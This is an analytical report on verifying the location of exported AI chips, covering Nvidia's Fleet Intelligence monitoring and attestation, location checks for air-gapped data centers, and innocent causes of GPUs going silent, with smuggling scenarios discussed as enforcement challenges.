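Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and it is free. Most of its features are for maintenance, such as finding GPUs that are overheating, idle or about to fail. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

The operator installs the open-source host agent on each server and enrolls it with a code from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the agent exchanges the code for login credentials and stores the addresses of Nvidia's servers, including one for nonces. By default, it then sends health data every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every 24 hours. Operators can set inventories and attestations to run as often as every five minutes, or request an integrity check at any time.

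Nvidia explained at the May launch that, for that check, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it doesn't show whether the GPU is in Johor or Shenzhen.

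The attestation works only on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but can't attest those chips. For them, Nvidia has to rely on reports from software on the owner's server, and the owner could alter that software. This is a serious gap for export enforcement because Hopper chips are among those Washington has spent years trying to control. The earlier demonstration of timed replies used H100s, so the limitation seems to be in Fleet Intelligence, not the chips.

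Operators can also switch the reporting off. One setting disables attestation, and one command removes the agent's credentials, so it sends nothing until someone enrolls it again. Nvidia recommends the command for retiring a machine or fixing login problems. Being able to turn reporting off is sensible in a maintenance tool, but enforcement needs a contract or law requiring the owner to keep the agent running.

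For servers without network access, the agent has an offline mode that collects data for a set time, five minutes in Nvidia's example, and writes it to local CSV or JSON files. Someone could carry these files to an auditor. They are useful for diagnosing a faulty GPU, but they are weak evidence of its location because anyone can edit them and no landmark has timed a response from the chip.

### What Nvidia documents about location and what the press infers

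The manual explains fairly clearly how Fleet Intelligence establishes a chip's identity. It is much vaguer about location, which Nvidia's press release of November 30, 2026, also lists as something customers can verify.

The most visible location information is the "compute zone," which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as a group of machines in similar locations, for instance by data center, state or country. The operator names the zone. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the agent passes this label along, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned." So a label reading "Johor" records where the operator says the machine is.

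Nvidia's technical reference for the inventory report also includes a field for city, country, latitude and longitude, with a sample machine in Baltimore. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a separate location field for the compute zone. Neither field shows whether the location comes from the operator, the machine's internet address or a measurement.

Press reports make stronger claims. PC Guide, citing Reuters, says the software estimates a chip's location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as IP geolocation. IP geolocation looks up an internet address in a database. Tom's Hardware concluded from the compute zones alone that the software can detect the hardware's location, but that doesn't follow if operators choose the zone labels. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reported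 the new requirement under a headline about "hardware-level location tracking." Nvidia, however, documents a program on the server and says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

The agent's published settings include intervals for health data, inventories and attestations, but none for a timed challenge. The Reuters account may well be right anyway, because Nvidia could time messages at its own end without describing this in the agent's manual. If Nvidia times ordinary HTTPS traffic, it may be measuring the distance to a server or even a proxy.

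Suppose an operator moves a Blackwell rack from Johor to Shenzhen and sends its traffic through a proxy left in Johor. The compute zone still reads "Johor," and the internet address still belongs to Johor. The GPUs are genuine, so they pass attestation. The inventory shows a gap of a few days while the rack was in transit, but maintenance could also cause such a gap. A landmark in Singapore that timed the GPUs' signatures would expose the move, because none would come back within 26 ms anymore.

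### The requirement of November 30, 2026

Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds as part of a larger compliance program. Its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls on November 17. Nvidia is now looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. It is also forming a team to assess the national security risks of its products and customers, and will keep visiting customers' sites to check that shipped products are still there.

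Nvidia will also apply new BIS rules on remote access to chips worldwide. Martin reports that the rules, issued in November, require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

Nvidia gave no start date for the Fleet Intelligence requirement. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia also didn't say which GPU generations the requirement covers, what happens to operators who refuse, or whether BIS will get the data outside audits. The choice of generations matters most for verification. If the requirement includes Hopper, many machines will report without attestation, and if it doesn't, those chips won't have to report at all.

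Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but it didn't say how many are in use worldwide. The share covered must be small, because Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone is more than four times as high, and Nvidia says its own DGX Cloud runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Single customers can also be very large. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that two companies in the Gulf were each approved for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. The 100,000 figure also doesn't show how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States, or how many support attestation.

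The requirement fits one of the two biggest known cases, since Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. It fits less well with the shell company that takes delivery in Malaysia and disappears, because such a buyer would never install the agent. To notice the missing installation, Nvidia would need a list of the GPUs each neocloud has bought, including those bought through resellers, and would have to follow up on every GPU that failed to enroll.

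Legitimate operators have a strong reason to cooperate because they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried about delays for honest buyers who had already passed background checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. These incentives may make it easier to get a firewall rule approved than the technical debate suggests, at least at commercial sites.

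### Does the reporting channel create a new danger?

Security staff have good reason to dislike new outgoing connections, because intruders use them to carry away stolen data. Careful operators therefore keep the list of permitted destinations short. Fleet Intelligence also puts the same program on GPU servers at many companies, so a serious flaw in it could expose them all. Its data would be worth stealing too, since power and utilization figures can reveal when a company is training a large model, and a central record of where the world's GPUs are would interest a foreign military.

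The agent has already had at least one flaw of this sort. Nvidia's *Releases* log for the software lists a fix in version 1.3.0 against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request for data. The danger was probably modest, because by default the agent accepts such requests only from an administrator on the same server. The fix also shows why publishing the code is useful, since outsiders can see what was wrong and whether Nvidia repaired it.

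In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied publicly in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, saying hackers could exploit them. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced the monitoring software in December, adding that the software only reads data and can't change how a GPU works.

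This is a good answer to the fear of remote shutdown, since a location check needs no power over the chip. The GPU only receives a random number and returns a signature. It is a weaker answer to the fear of tracking. In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as an optional way to keep GPUs healthy. Less than a year later, it announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use the software, and listed verifying location as a purpose. Buyers in other countries may reasonably wonder what further conditions will follow.

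The public code also covers only part of the system. Customers can read the agent's source and have it write sample output to a file to see what data it would send. They can't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way or see who uses the data there. The older user guide lists a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change.

Much of the risk comes from telemetry that a location check doesn't need. A landmark needs the chip's identity and signature, but not its temperature or workload. The agent already has settings that leave performance figures and event logs out of its reports, though Nvidia's November announcement didn't specify which data neoclouds must send. A separate program that handled only location challenges would be shorter and easier to audit, and the operator could restrict it to a few landmark addresses and log every message. Many commercial data centers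 could probably accept such a program, but a laboratory that handles state secrets may have to refuse it because its rules can forbid any outside connection.

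## What can be verified in a data center with no outside connection?

The operator of an air-gapped data center can show that its chips are in the building, but usually only if a person or device that the regulator trusts has been inside. A landmark elsewhere can't time the chips' replies because there is no connection to carry them. Records that the chips sign and someone later carries out show that the chips were working, but not where. Possible substitutes for remote timing range from a timing device that an inspector brings to a written certificate from the operator.

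### Who runs air-gapped AI sites?

Defense ministries and intelligence agencies isolate computers so that no one can break in or send out secrets over an outside connection. Some banks do the same with their most sensitive systems. Governments also buy isolated clouds. Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for classified American work, and Google sells a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building with no connection to Google or the internet. Export checks don't concern chips that stay in the United States, so the relevant sites are abroad, such as an allied defense ministry's computing center.

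There seem to be no public figures on how many AI data centers are air-gapped or how many exported chips they hold. TechNet, an American technology trade group that opposes the Chip Security Act in its current form, says modern data centers "frequently operate in secure or air-gapped environments," but gives no number. Its description also includes secure sites with limited connectivity, which may still be able to respond to a landmark. Air-gapped sites are probably a minority, since many of the largest buyers of AI chips are cloud companies whose customers reach the chips over a network, but this isn't enough to estimate whether their share is closer to 1% or 10%.

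### Isolated, one-way and private networks

A fully isolated site has no cable or radio link to the outside, and staff carry data in and out on drives. Other sites use a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. It can be as simple as an optical fiber with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. With an inward diode, a site can receive software updates but send nothing, so a landmark's challenge could get in but the signature couldn't get out. An outward diode lets data out but not in, so neither kind allows a round trip.

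A site could install one data diode in each direction, but security measures might still ruin the timing measurements. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a closed site that can hold outgoing messages and send them in batches or at random times, so that nobody can hide information in their timing. Random delays of up to a second would make the link useless for locating chips.

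A private network connects the site to other buildings but not to the open internet. For example, a bank might have a leased line between its data center in Johor and its office in Singapore. A regulator could put a landmark in the Singapore office and time replies over that line in the usual way.

The landmark has to do the timing, though. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says that if a chip works out its own position by pinging well-known servers, the owner of a private data center can impersonate them. The chip would then wrongly calculate that it is, for example, 5 ms from a Google server. Best proposes making the servers prove their identity too.

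### What a signed log can show

Suppose a regulator sends the Johor site a drive of random numbers on Monday, and the site sends back the GPUs' signatures on Friday. The signatures prove only that each GPU's key was working at some point between those days. If the GPUs are in Shenzhen, an accomplice in Johor can email the numbers there, receive the signatures within seconds and copy them onto the drive. The log would look the same as if the GPUs were in Johor.

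Adding more entries doesn't solve this. If a new random number arrives every hour through an inward diode, the GPUs can't sign it before it arrives, but the owner could switch them off for a week, ship them and then have them sign the whole week's numbers at once. With an outward diode, signatures can leave every hour, but no fresh numbers come in, so the GPUs could produce a week's signatures in advance.

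If the chip had an internal clock that its owner couldn't reset, the clock would reveal the missing week. It could be far less accurate than a clock used to measure distance. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 10 parts per million drifts by less than a second a day.

### A sealed landmark inside the site

The regulator could instead put a landmark inside the building. It would be a sealed box with its own clock and signing key, connected to the servers but not to the outside. The box would send challenges, time the replies and keep a record for someone to collect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that the secured devices it discusses for governing AI chips can themselves serve as landmarks, and that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it very precisely.

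Inside a building, the signal's travel time is negligible, and most of the delay comes from the GPU signing its reply. Even a 5 ms reply is fast enough to rule out someone forwarding the Johor box's challenges to China over a hidden cable.

However, the box shows only that the GPUs are near it. If the owner moves the box and the GPUs to Shenzhen together, the timings stay the same. The IAPS plan requires landmarks to have verifiable locations. Other landmarks can check a connected one by pinging it, but they can't ping a box behind an air gap. A second box in the same room could confirm that the first is nearby, but someone would then have to establish where the second box is.

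This regress ends only with something the owner doesn't control. An inspector could install the box, attach it to the building and return to examine the seal. The casing could also erase the box's key if someone opened it or pulled it off the wall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions a more drastic version for AI chips, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering.

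Satellite positioning might let the box check its own location between visits. IAPS suggests using authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, which are harder to forge than ordinary GPS. The site would have to install an antenna and run a cable from it to the box. But IAPS warns in its 2024 study that protected signals may be vulnerable to replay, in which someone records the real signal in one place and plays it back in another.

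The GPUs could also help show that the box hasn't moved. Suppose the box has a battery and challenges every GPU once an hour. Nobody can realistically ship two-ton racks to China while they are running, so a move would leave a long gap in the GPUs' responses. Moving them in batches wouldn't hide this, because the first GPUs to leave would stop responding long before the box could reach their new location. A long power cut would leave a similar gap, so a gap would justify a visit but not an accusation. A record without gaps would be good evidence that the box and the GPUs hadn't moved since the last inspection, as long as the seal and the keys were intact.

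The site has to let an outsider's device stay permanently in one of its most sensitive rooms. Its security staff will want to know what the device records and what leaves the building.

### Capturing evidence without releasing secrets

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has designed a system for a harder version of this problem. It would let rival states check what each other's AI data centers are computing without revealing the data.

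In this design, a fiber splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. A simple device called a network tap turns the copy into hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. The site keeps the data, and only the hashes leave the building. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the site has to send the matching data to computers in an isolated room on its premises. Each side's computers check the data separately, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. By default, the result contains almost no information beyond which hashes passed.

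The site also receives a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a related system with a gateway that removes messages hidden in packet headers and the timing of traffic. Where the system needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, so neither can choose them. Joint generation would be useful for a location check, because the site's operator might suspect that a landmark's "random" challenge was a coded command.

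A location check could release much less than either system, perhaps just each chip's identity, the date and a pass or fail. But the site couldn't check a GPU's signature by recomputing it, as it does with a hash, because it doesn't have the secret key. Some signature methods make it possible to hide a little data in a valid signature, so a cautious site would keep the signatures inside and release only the results. The regulator would then have to trust the computer that checked the signatures.

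That trust is hard to establish. Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than very simple chips. Cankaya's system, still a working draft, avoids the problem by giving each side its own computer. It also assumes guards or cameras, continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and occasional inspections of the equipment. Those measures may be reasonable for a treaty between the United States and China, but they are far more than a bank should need to show that its GPUs are still in Johor.

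### A portable landmark

An inspector could bring a portable landmark instead of leaving a box in the data center. It could be a laptop-sized device holding the list of chips that should be there. The inspector would plug it into the internal network, measure how long each GPU takes to return a signature, and leave with the results.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest something close to this. They note that someone could forge the serial numbers on chips and racks, and that it would be more reliable to have each powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Those replicas couldn't have signed a cryptographic challenge. An owner also couldn't show the same GPUs at two sites, because each key would appear on only one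 site's list.

Timing still matters inside the building, because a replica could contain a small computer that forwards challenges to the real GPU in China. In Johor, a reply within the usual 13 ms would rule this out. The inspector could test all 10,000 GPUs at a large site in about half an hour, whereas people reading serial numbers can usually check only a sample.

The result shows only where the chips were during the visit, and the owner could start moving them the next day. The site also has to connect an outsider's device to its network, and many secure sites won't let such a device leave afterward in case it has recorded something. The inspector could leave the device behind and take only a printed list. To reassure the site beforehand, the inspector could bring two identical devices and let the site's staff choose one to take apart.

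### A brief supervised connection

The site could also connect to outside landmarks for a few minutes while both sides watch. This avoids the regress because the regulator can independently check where the landmarks are. A successful test would show that the GPUs were within a few hundred kilometers of a landmark at that moment.

To run the location check, an air-gapped site would have to connect temporarily to an outside network. Malicious software already inside could use that connection to send out data, and a link running at one gigabit per second can carry 75 gigabytes in ten minutes. The check itself needs only 20 megabytes for 10,000 GPUs, with each GPU sending twenty signatures of about 100 bytes. A gateway that allowed only messages of the expected size and number would greatly reduce what could leak, but it would have to avoid delaying each exchange by more than a few milliseconds.

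Some sites could accept a short outside connection during maintenance, after disconnecting the storage that holds their sensitive data. Others have rules that forbid even a short connection and would need a portable or permanent landmark instead.

### Chips that check on their neighbors

Chips could also monitor one another. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a technology in which neighboring systems keep pinging each other. If someone removes one, the others detect that it is gone. "So you don't know exactly where they are, but you know they're together," Tehranipoor said.

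As Tehranipoor acknowledges, a whole neighborhood of GPUs could be moved together. The GPUs in a rack are the same distance from one another in Shenzhen as in Johor, so every check would succeed once the rack was running again. Neighbor checks would be good at catching an employee who stole a few GPUs from a large cluster, but much worse at catching the known smuggling schemes, in which whole servers change hands. A shell company that sends its servers on to China without unpacking them never sets up a neighborhood to check.

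Neighbor checks become more useful if someone can locate even one GPU in the group. An inspector with little time could test a few randomly chosen GPUs with a portable landmark and rely on neighbor checks for the rest. The GPUs would have to time one another's replies, because otherwise a distant GPU could take part over the internet. They could also keep signed logs of these checks for the next inspector to collect, though the logs would need trustworthy clocks to reveal a period when the whole cluster was off.

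The site would have to run the extra software and trust that hidden programs couldn't use the messages between GPUs as a new way to communicate, but it wouldn't have to admit anyone between inspections.

### Certification by the operator

The least technical substitute is a signed statement from the company that runs the site. The Chip Security Act would allow this in some cases. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the statement would have to come from a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists "legal attestations" among the mechanisms the bill might lead to. These are promises made by people, unlike the attestations that chips sign.

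A certificate proves that an identifiable company has vouched for the chips and may face penalties if it lied. This is useful when an American cloud company runs an isolated data center for an allied government, because the company has a great deal to lose. It is less useful when a foreign defense ministry runs the site itself, since no American company controls the chips. The certificate also depends on the honesty of the people who prepare it. Super Micro is an American company, yet the men accused of smuggling its servers include an executive and another senior employee.

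| Substitute | What the regulator must trust | What it proves | How fresh the proof is | What the site must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log carried out later | The chips' keys | The chips worked between two dates | As old as the log | Letting records out |
| Sealed landmark | The keys, the box and its position | The chips are near the box | Hourly inside, but the regulator waits for the record | A permanent outside device and visits to check it |
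| Portable landmark | The keys, the inspector and the device | The chips were in or near the building | True on the day of the visit | A visitor and a device on the internal network |
| Brief supervised connection | The keys and the outside landmarks | The chips were within a certain distance of a landmark | True during the connection | A temporary end to isolation |
| Neighbor checks | The keys, the software and any clocks used | The chips are still together | As old as the latest log | Extra software and letting records out |
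| Operator certification | The company and its staff | Someone accountable has vouched for the chips | As old as the certificate | Control by an American company |

For most air-gapped sites, the portable landmark looks like the best option. It adds little work to an inspection and exposes replicas that might pass a visual check. It hasn't had the kind of public demonstration that remote timing has had with H100s, so a trial at a cooperative isolated site would be a sensible next step.

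### A small exception or a loophole?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say air-gapped sites are no reason to reject it, because people can check the sites that remote timing can't reach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it is a myth that secure facilities have no way to comply.

Smugglers might then claim that their sites are air-gapped. Suppose smugglers run 10 of 1,000 foreign sites, and 20 of the honest sites are air-gapped. If every smuggler also claims to be air-gapped, only 30 sites would claim the exception, but a third of those claims would be false and all the smugglers would be among them. This would be a serious loophole if an air-gapped site only had to submit a form.

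If inspectors visited every site that claimed to be air-gapped, however, the exemption would help enforcement, because 30 visits would cover all 10 smugglers. But if there were 300 honest air-gapped sites instead of 20, inspectors would have to make 310 visits to reach the same 10 smugglers. TechNet argues against requiring location checks because, it says, air gaps are common. If that is true, a lightly checked exemption would also be dangerous.

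Visits are also less reliable if the owner knows about them in advance. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version passed by a House committee in March calls for "periodic" audits, which needn't be random or at short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, worries that owners could remove incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Advance notice would also help an owner who had diverted GPUs to get them back or find convincing replicas in time.

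The June version of the bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would, with some qualifications, require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is exported. It doesn't give air-gapped sites a general exemption from verification. The dispute is over whether the Commerce Department would accept a weak mechanism, such as a certificate, where a stronger one was possible.

Some false claims of air-gapping should also be easy to spot. A neocloud's customers reach its GPUs over a network, so the company can't plausibly claim that its whole business is air-gapped. Megaspeed would have had trouble making this claim about most of its chips. A company could still claim to keep an isolated cluster for a government client, but BIS could ask the client to confirm this before the chips ship.

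## Why do chips that have not been diverted stop reporting?

A chip can answer a landmark only while it is installed, switched on and connected, so chips that have not been diverted often stop reporting. Once a data center is running, most silences last minutes or hours and end when a server restarts or a technician replaces a part. Silences of several months occur mainly when chips are in a warehouse or waiting for a building to be finished. Someone can also divert a chip during that wait, before it has ever run at its declared site.

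### Shipping, customs and installation

Suppose a manufacturer assembles a server for the data center in Johor. The GPUs run briefly at the factory while staff test the server, and could respond to a landmark from there. The manufacturer then crates the server, and the GPUs have no power until someone plugs it in in Johor.

The trip should take days by air or weeks by sea, and it leaves records. Avellar and Grunewald list the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that travels with the goods, and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs. An investigator can compare these with the export license.

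Companies and governments can delay shipments with little warning. After Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, Nvidia had its manufacturers halt deliveries of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries until it had worked out how to comply. Faisal (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Goods can also get stuck at the border. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* describes a case in which Washington allowed the export but China's customs authorities refused the import.

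After delivery, the GPUs still can't report until workers install the racks, cooling and cables, which can take weeks at a large site. Someone also has to set up the host agent and open the firewall to the landmark.

A license doesn't prove that a chip has shipped. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026. There is no public count of how many arrived. If a register listed chips from the day of approval, many of those that weren't reporting could be chips that never left the factory.

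### Chips that wait for permission

The largest reported stock of chips that are not reporting is in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 H200s were in storage in early November 2026, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was holding back large imports because it didn't want to depend more on American technology.

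This stockpile is bigger than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and almost six times the 100,000 or so GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. At about $27,000 per chip, the price The Standard gives for Chinese orders, it is worth around $16 billion.

Some of the chips may have been in storage for most of a year. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that almost no chips had shipped in eight months of export licensing before ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Neither report gives the date the stored chips arrived.

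Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had already shipped small quantities of these chips indirectly, though they didn't say how many. High prices make this tempting. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. A landmark would not detect a crate leaving the warehouse, because the chips in it were already not responding.

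According to The Next Web, Beijing wants companies to keep the delivered hardware in Hong Kong. Chips installed there could start replying, but Hong Kong borders Shenzhen. The timing of a reply could distinguish the two cities only if the landmark were very close and there were almost no delay.

The Hong Kong stockpile is unusual because it results from a disagreement between two governments, so we can't use it to estimate what share of chips sold to Malaysia or the Gulf spend months in a warehouse. Public figures for those countries are lacking.

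### Chips that wait for power or a building

Chips can arrive before there is anywhere to plug them in. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was a shortage of powered buildings and that it had chips in inventory it couldn't plug in. He didn't say how many chips.

Nvidia seems to expect such delays among its smaller customers. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the company can take chips back from a neocloud if the data center meant to house them falls behind schedule. Taking them back would shorten some of the periods without reports, but the chips would have to be shipped again, to another buyer, before they first reported.

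When a data center is finished late, the chips waiting to be installed there don't report, and a large site could have tens of thousands of them. The delay can easily last months, since the owner may be waiting for a substation or a grid connection. An inspector can fairly easily confirm that the building isn't ready, and the electricity company can say when it will supply power. But confirming that a data center in Johor is unfinished, for example, would only explain why the chips aren't running there, not show that they are still in a nearby warehouse.

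### Idle or switched off?

An idle GPU has no work, but it has power and its server is running, so the host agent can pass on a challenge and the GPU can sign it. This matters because GPUs are often idle. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a supercomputing center in Illinois. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, yet the monitoring software collected data from all the GPUs every minute. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, cites a median utilization of about 52% at Microsoft. If idle GPUs couldn't respond, roughly half the chips in these clusters would be silent at any moment.

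A GPU can't respond when its server is switched off. An operator may shut servers down to save electricity, to let electricians work on the building, or because a customer has left and not been replaced. Many servers contain a small management computer that stays on as long as the server is plugged in. It may reply to a ping, but it can't sign messages on the GPUs' behalf.

An owner's claim that the chips were idle therefore doesn't explain why they stopped reporting unless the owner also turned the servers off. The building's electricity use can help show whether the servers were off, because switching off thousands of GPUs should produce a visible drop.

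### How often GPUs break

Avellar and Grunewald use the Illinois data to estimate that data centers physically replace about 0.45% of their GPUs each year. A site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year.

The estimate is based on only six replacements. The center replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days because they wouldn't start, and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. That is 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. With so few cases, the true combined rate could be from about 0.2% to 1%.

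GPUs also stop reporting when something else in the server fails. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. That is at least fifty times the replacement rate, but the two figures measure different things. A broken power supply can stop eight healthy GPUs from reporting until a technician replaces it.

Total downtime is low, though. Cui and colleagues found that A100 servers were available about 99.4% of the time and H100 servers about 99.3%, which means nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. At the same rates, 60 to 70 of the 10,000 GPUs in Johor would be out of service at any moment.

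Even this overstates how much reporting would be lost, because a server that can't accept work may still be on. One H100 server was unavailable for 19 hours after a memory error, and an A100 server for 23 hours after a different fault. Operators first "drained" both servers, letting other jobs finish before restarting them. The healthy GPUs in each could probably have answered a landmark during much of that time. Another H100 server needed only a reboot and was back in two minutes.

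Repairs can take longer at a new site. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a new cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators, where the average time to return a faulty server to service fell from 55.5 hours to 5.0 hours over six months as automated checks improved. Outside technicians' schedules were the main cause of delay. Testing took about half of the original 55.5 hours, and a server has to be on for most tests. A regulator should therefore expect more and longer gaps from a site in its first months, which is also when the regulator knows least about it.

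### A failed job is not a silent chip

Much of the published data covers interruptions to AI training, because those cost the most money. Training can use thousands of GPUs in lockstep, so a fault in one may interrupt the work of all the others. The other GPUs stay on, though, and can still report their location.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If the site in Johor has eight GPUs per server, it has 1,250 servers and could have about three interruptions a day at that rate. Hardware caused 78% of Meta's interruptions, most often through faults in the GPUs' memory. About 23% came from the causes most likely to make a whole server unreachable: maintenance, reboots, faults in the operating system's core, and broken network switches or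 cables.

Many of the other faults leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes was enough in 73% of cases. The two figures differ too much to give a general rate, but in both studies some GPUs could be used again immediately after a failure, without repair.

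Lablup recorded 17 failures over 55 days in a cluster of 504 B200s in 63 servers. In two of them a machine was unreachable, and in two others a GPU dropped off its server's internal connection. In those four cases, a landmark would clearly have missed some replies. The other 13 included servers that had only become slow and faulty links between GPUs. In a much larger ByteDance system, unreachable machines made up 6.0% of failures and dropped GPUs 2.0%.

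Honest operators can't always explain what went wrong. When Lablup examined its records more closely, it identified 21 failures of individual servers, four of which had no known cause. In another case, a GPU repaired 254 rows of its memory over about 55 days without reporting a serious error. The server then stopped detecting the GPU, and the operators replaced it. An inspector who asked for the error log from before that point would have found no error code for the failure.

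### Network faults and missing software

A large cluster often has several separate networks. At the site Lablup studied, training, storage and management traffic each had their own. Location replies would probably use the management network, so a broken training cable wouldn't stop them.

Many alarming network statistics are less relevant to location reports. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average, and a finding that faults caused by congestion last an average of 72 minutes. Both figures concern traffic between GPUs during training. Congestion on the management network would mostly delay replies rather than stop them.

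Losing the outside connection is different because it stops every GPU in the building from reporting at once. The internet provider may have a fault, which its outage notice can confirm. An administrator may also delete the firewall rule that lets servers reach the landmark, and that problem can last for weeks if nobody at the site is watching for missed location checks.

The host agent can also fail for ordinary reasons. Someone may reinstall a server's operating system and forget the agent, the agent's login credentials may stop working, or an update may be incompatible with the GPU's driver. There seems to be no public measurement of how often this happens. The nearest evidence is about monitoring systems that exposed their data rather than failing to report. Crawford recounts that the security company Lava found 32 B300s reporting through systems that anyone on the internet could read.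 Their internet addresses appeared to be in China, although a proxy could also explain that. The finding shows that operators do misconfigure monitoring software, but not how many GPUs are missing from it.

### Spares, resale and retirement

Operators keep spare servers to replace broken ones. Lablup's site had three spares out of 63 servers, or about 5%, and Cui and colleagues calculated that large jobs would need about the same margin. A spare that is ready to take over within minutes has to be running, so it can report, but one stored on a shelf can't report and may stay there until something breaks.

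Chips also stop reporting when they are resold. Faisal reports that thousands of B300s came onto the resale market in November 2026, after the new rule on remote access made it harder to rent them to Chinese companies. Those already installed would be unplugged, shipped and left without power until they were installed at a new site. Diverted chips would also stop reporting when they were unplugged, so a missing signal alone would not distinguish a lawful sale from a diversion.

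A chip stops reporting permanently when it is retired or replaced. The owner may scrap it or return it to the manufacturer, and either should produce a document. But a GPU that won't start can't sign a challenge, so an inspector who finds one has to identify it by its serial number and appearance.

### The innocent causes compared

In this table, "measured" means a study counted it at one or more sites, "reported" means it comes from the press or a secondhand account, and "guess" means no good data support it.

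| Cause | Typical length of silence | What goes silent | Share or number of chips | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping and customs | Days to weeks (guess) | A shipment | Unknown | Waybill, carrier tracking, customs entry |
| Waiting for approval | Months (guess from press reports) | Anything from a shipment to a national stockpile | About 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong (reported) | Warehouse log, pending application |
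| Waiting for power or a building | Months (guess) | A whole site | Unknown | Electricity contract, site visit |
| Installation | Days to weeks (guess) | A rack or a whole site | Unknown | Installer's records |
| Reset or reboot | Minutes to a few hours (measured) | One server | At most 0.6–0.7% at a time (measured) | Server log |
| Hardware repair | 5 to 56 hours on average (measured at one cluster) | One server | 2–5% a month (reported by IBM) | Repair ticket |
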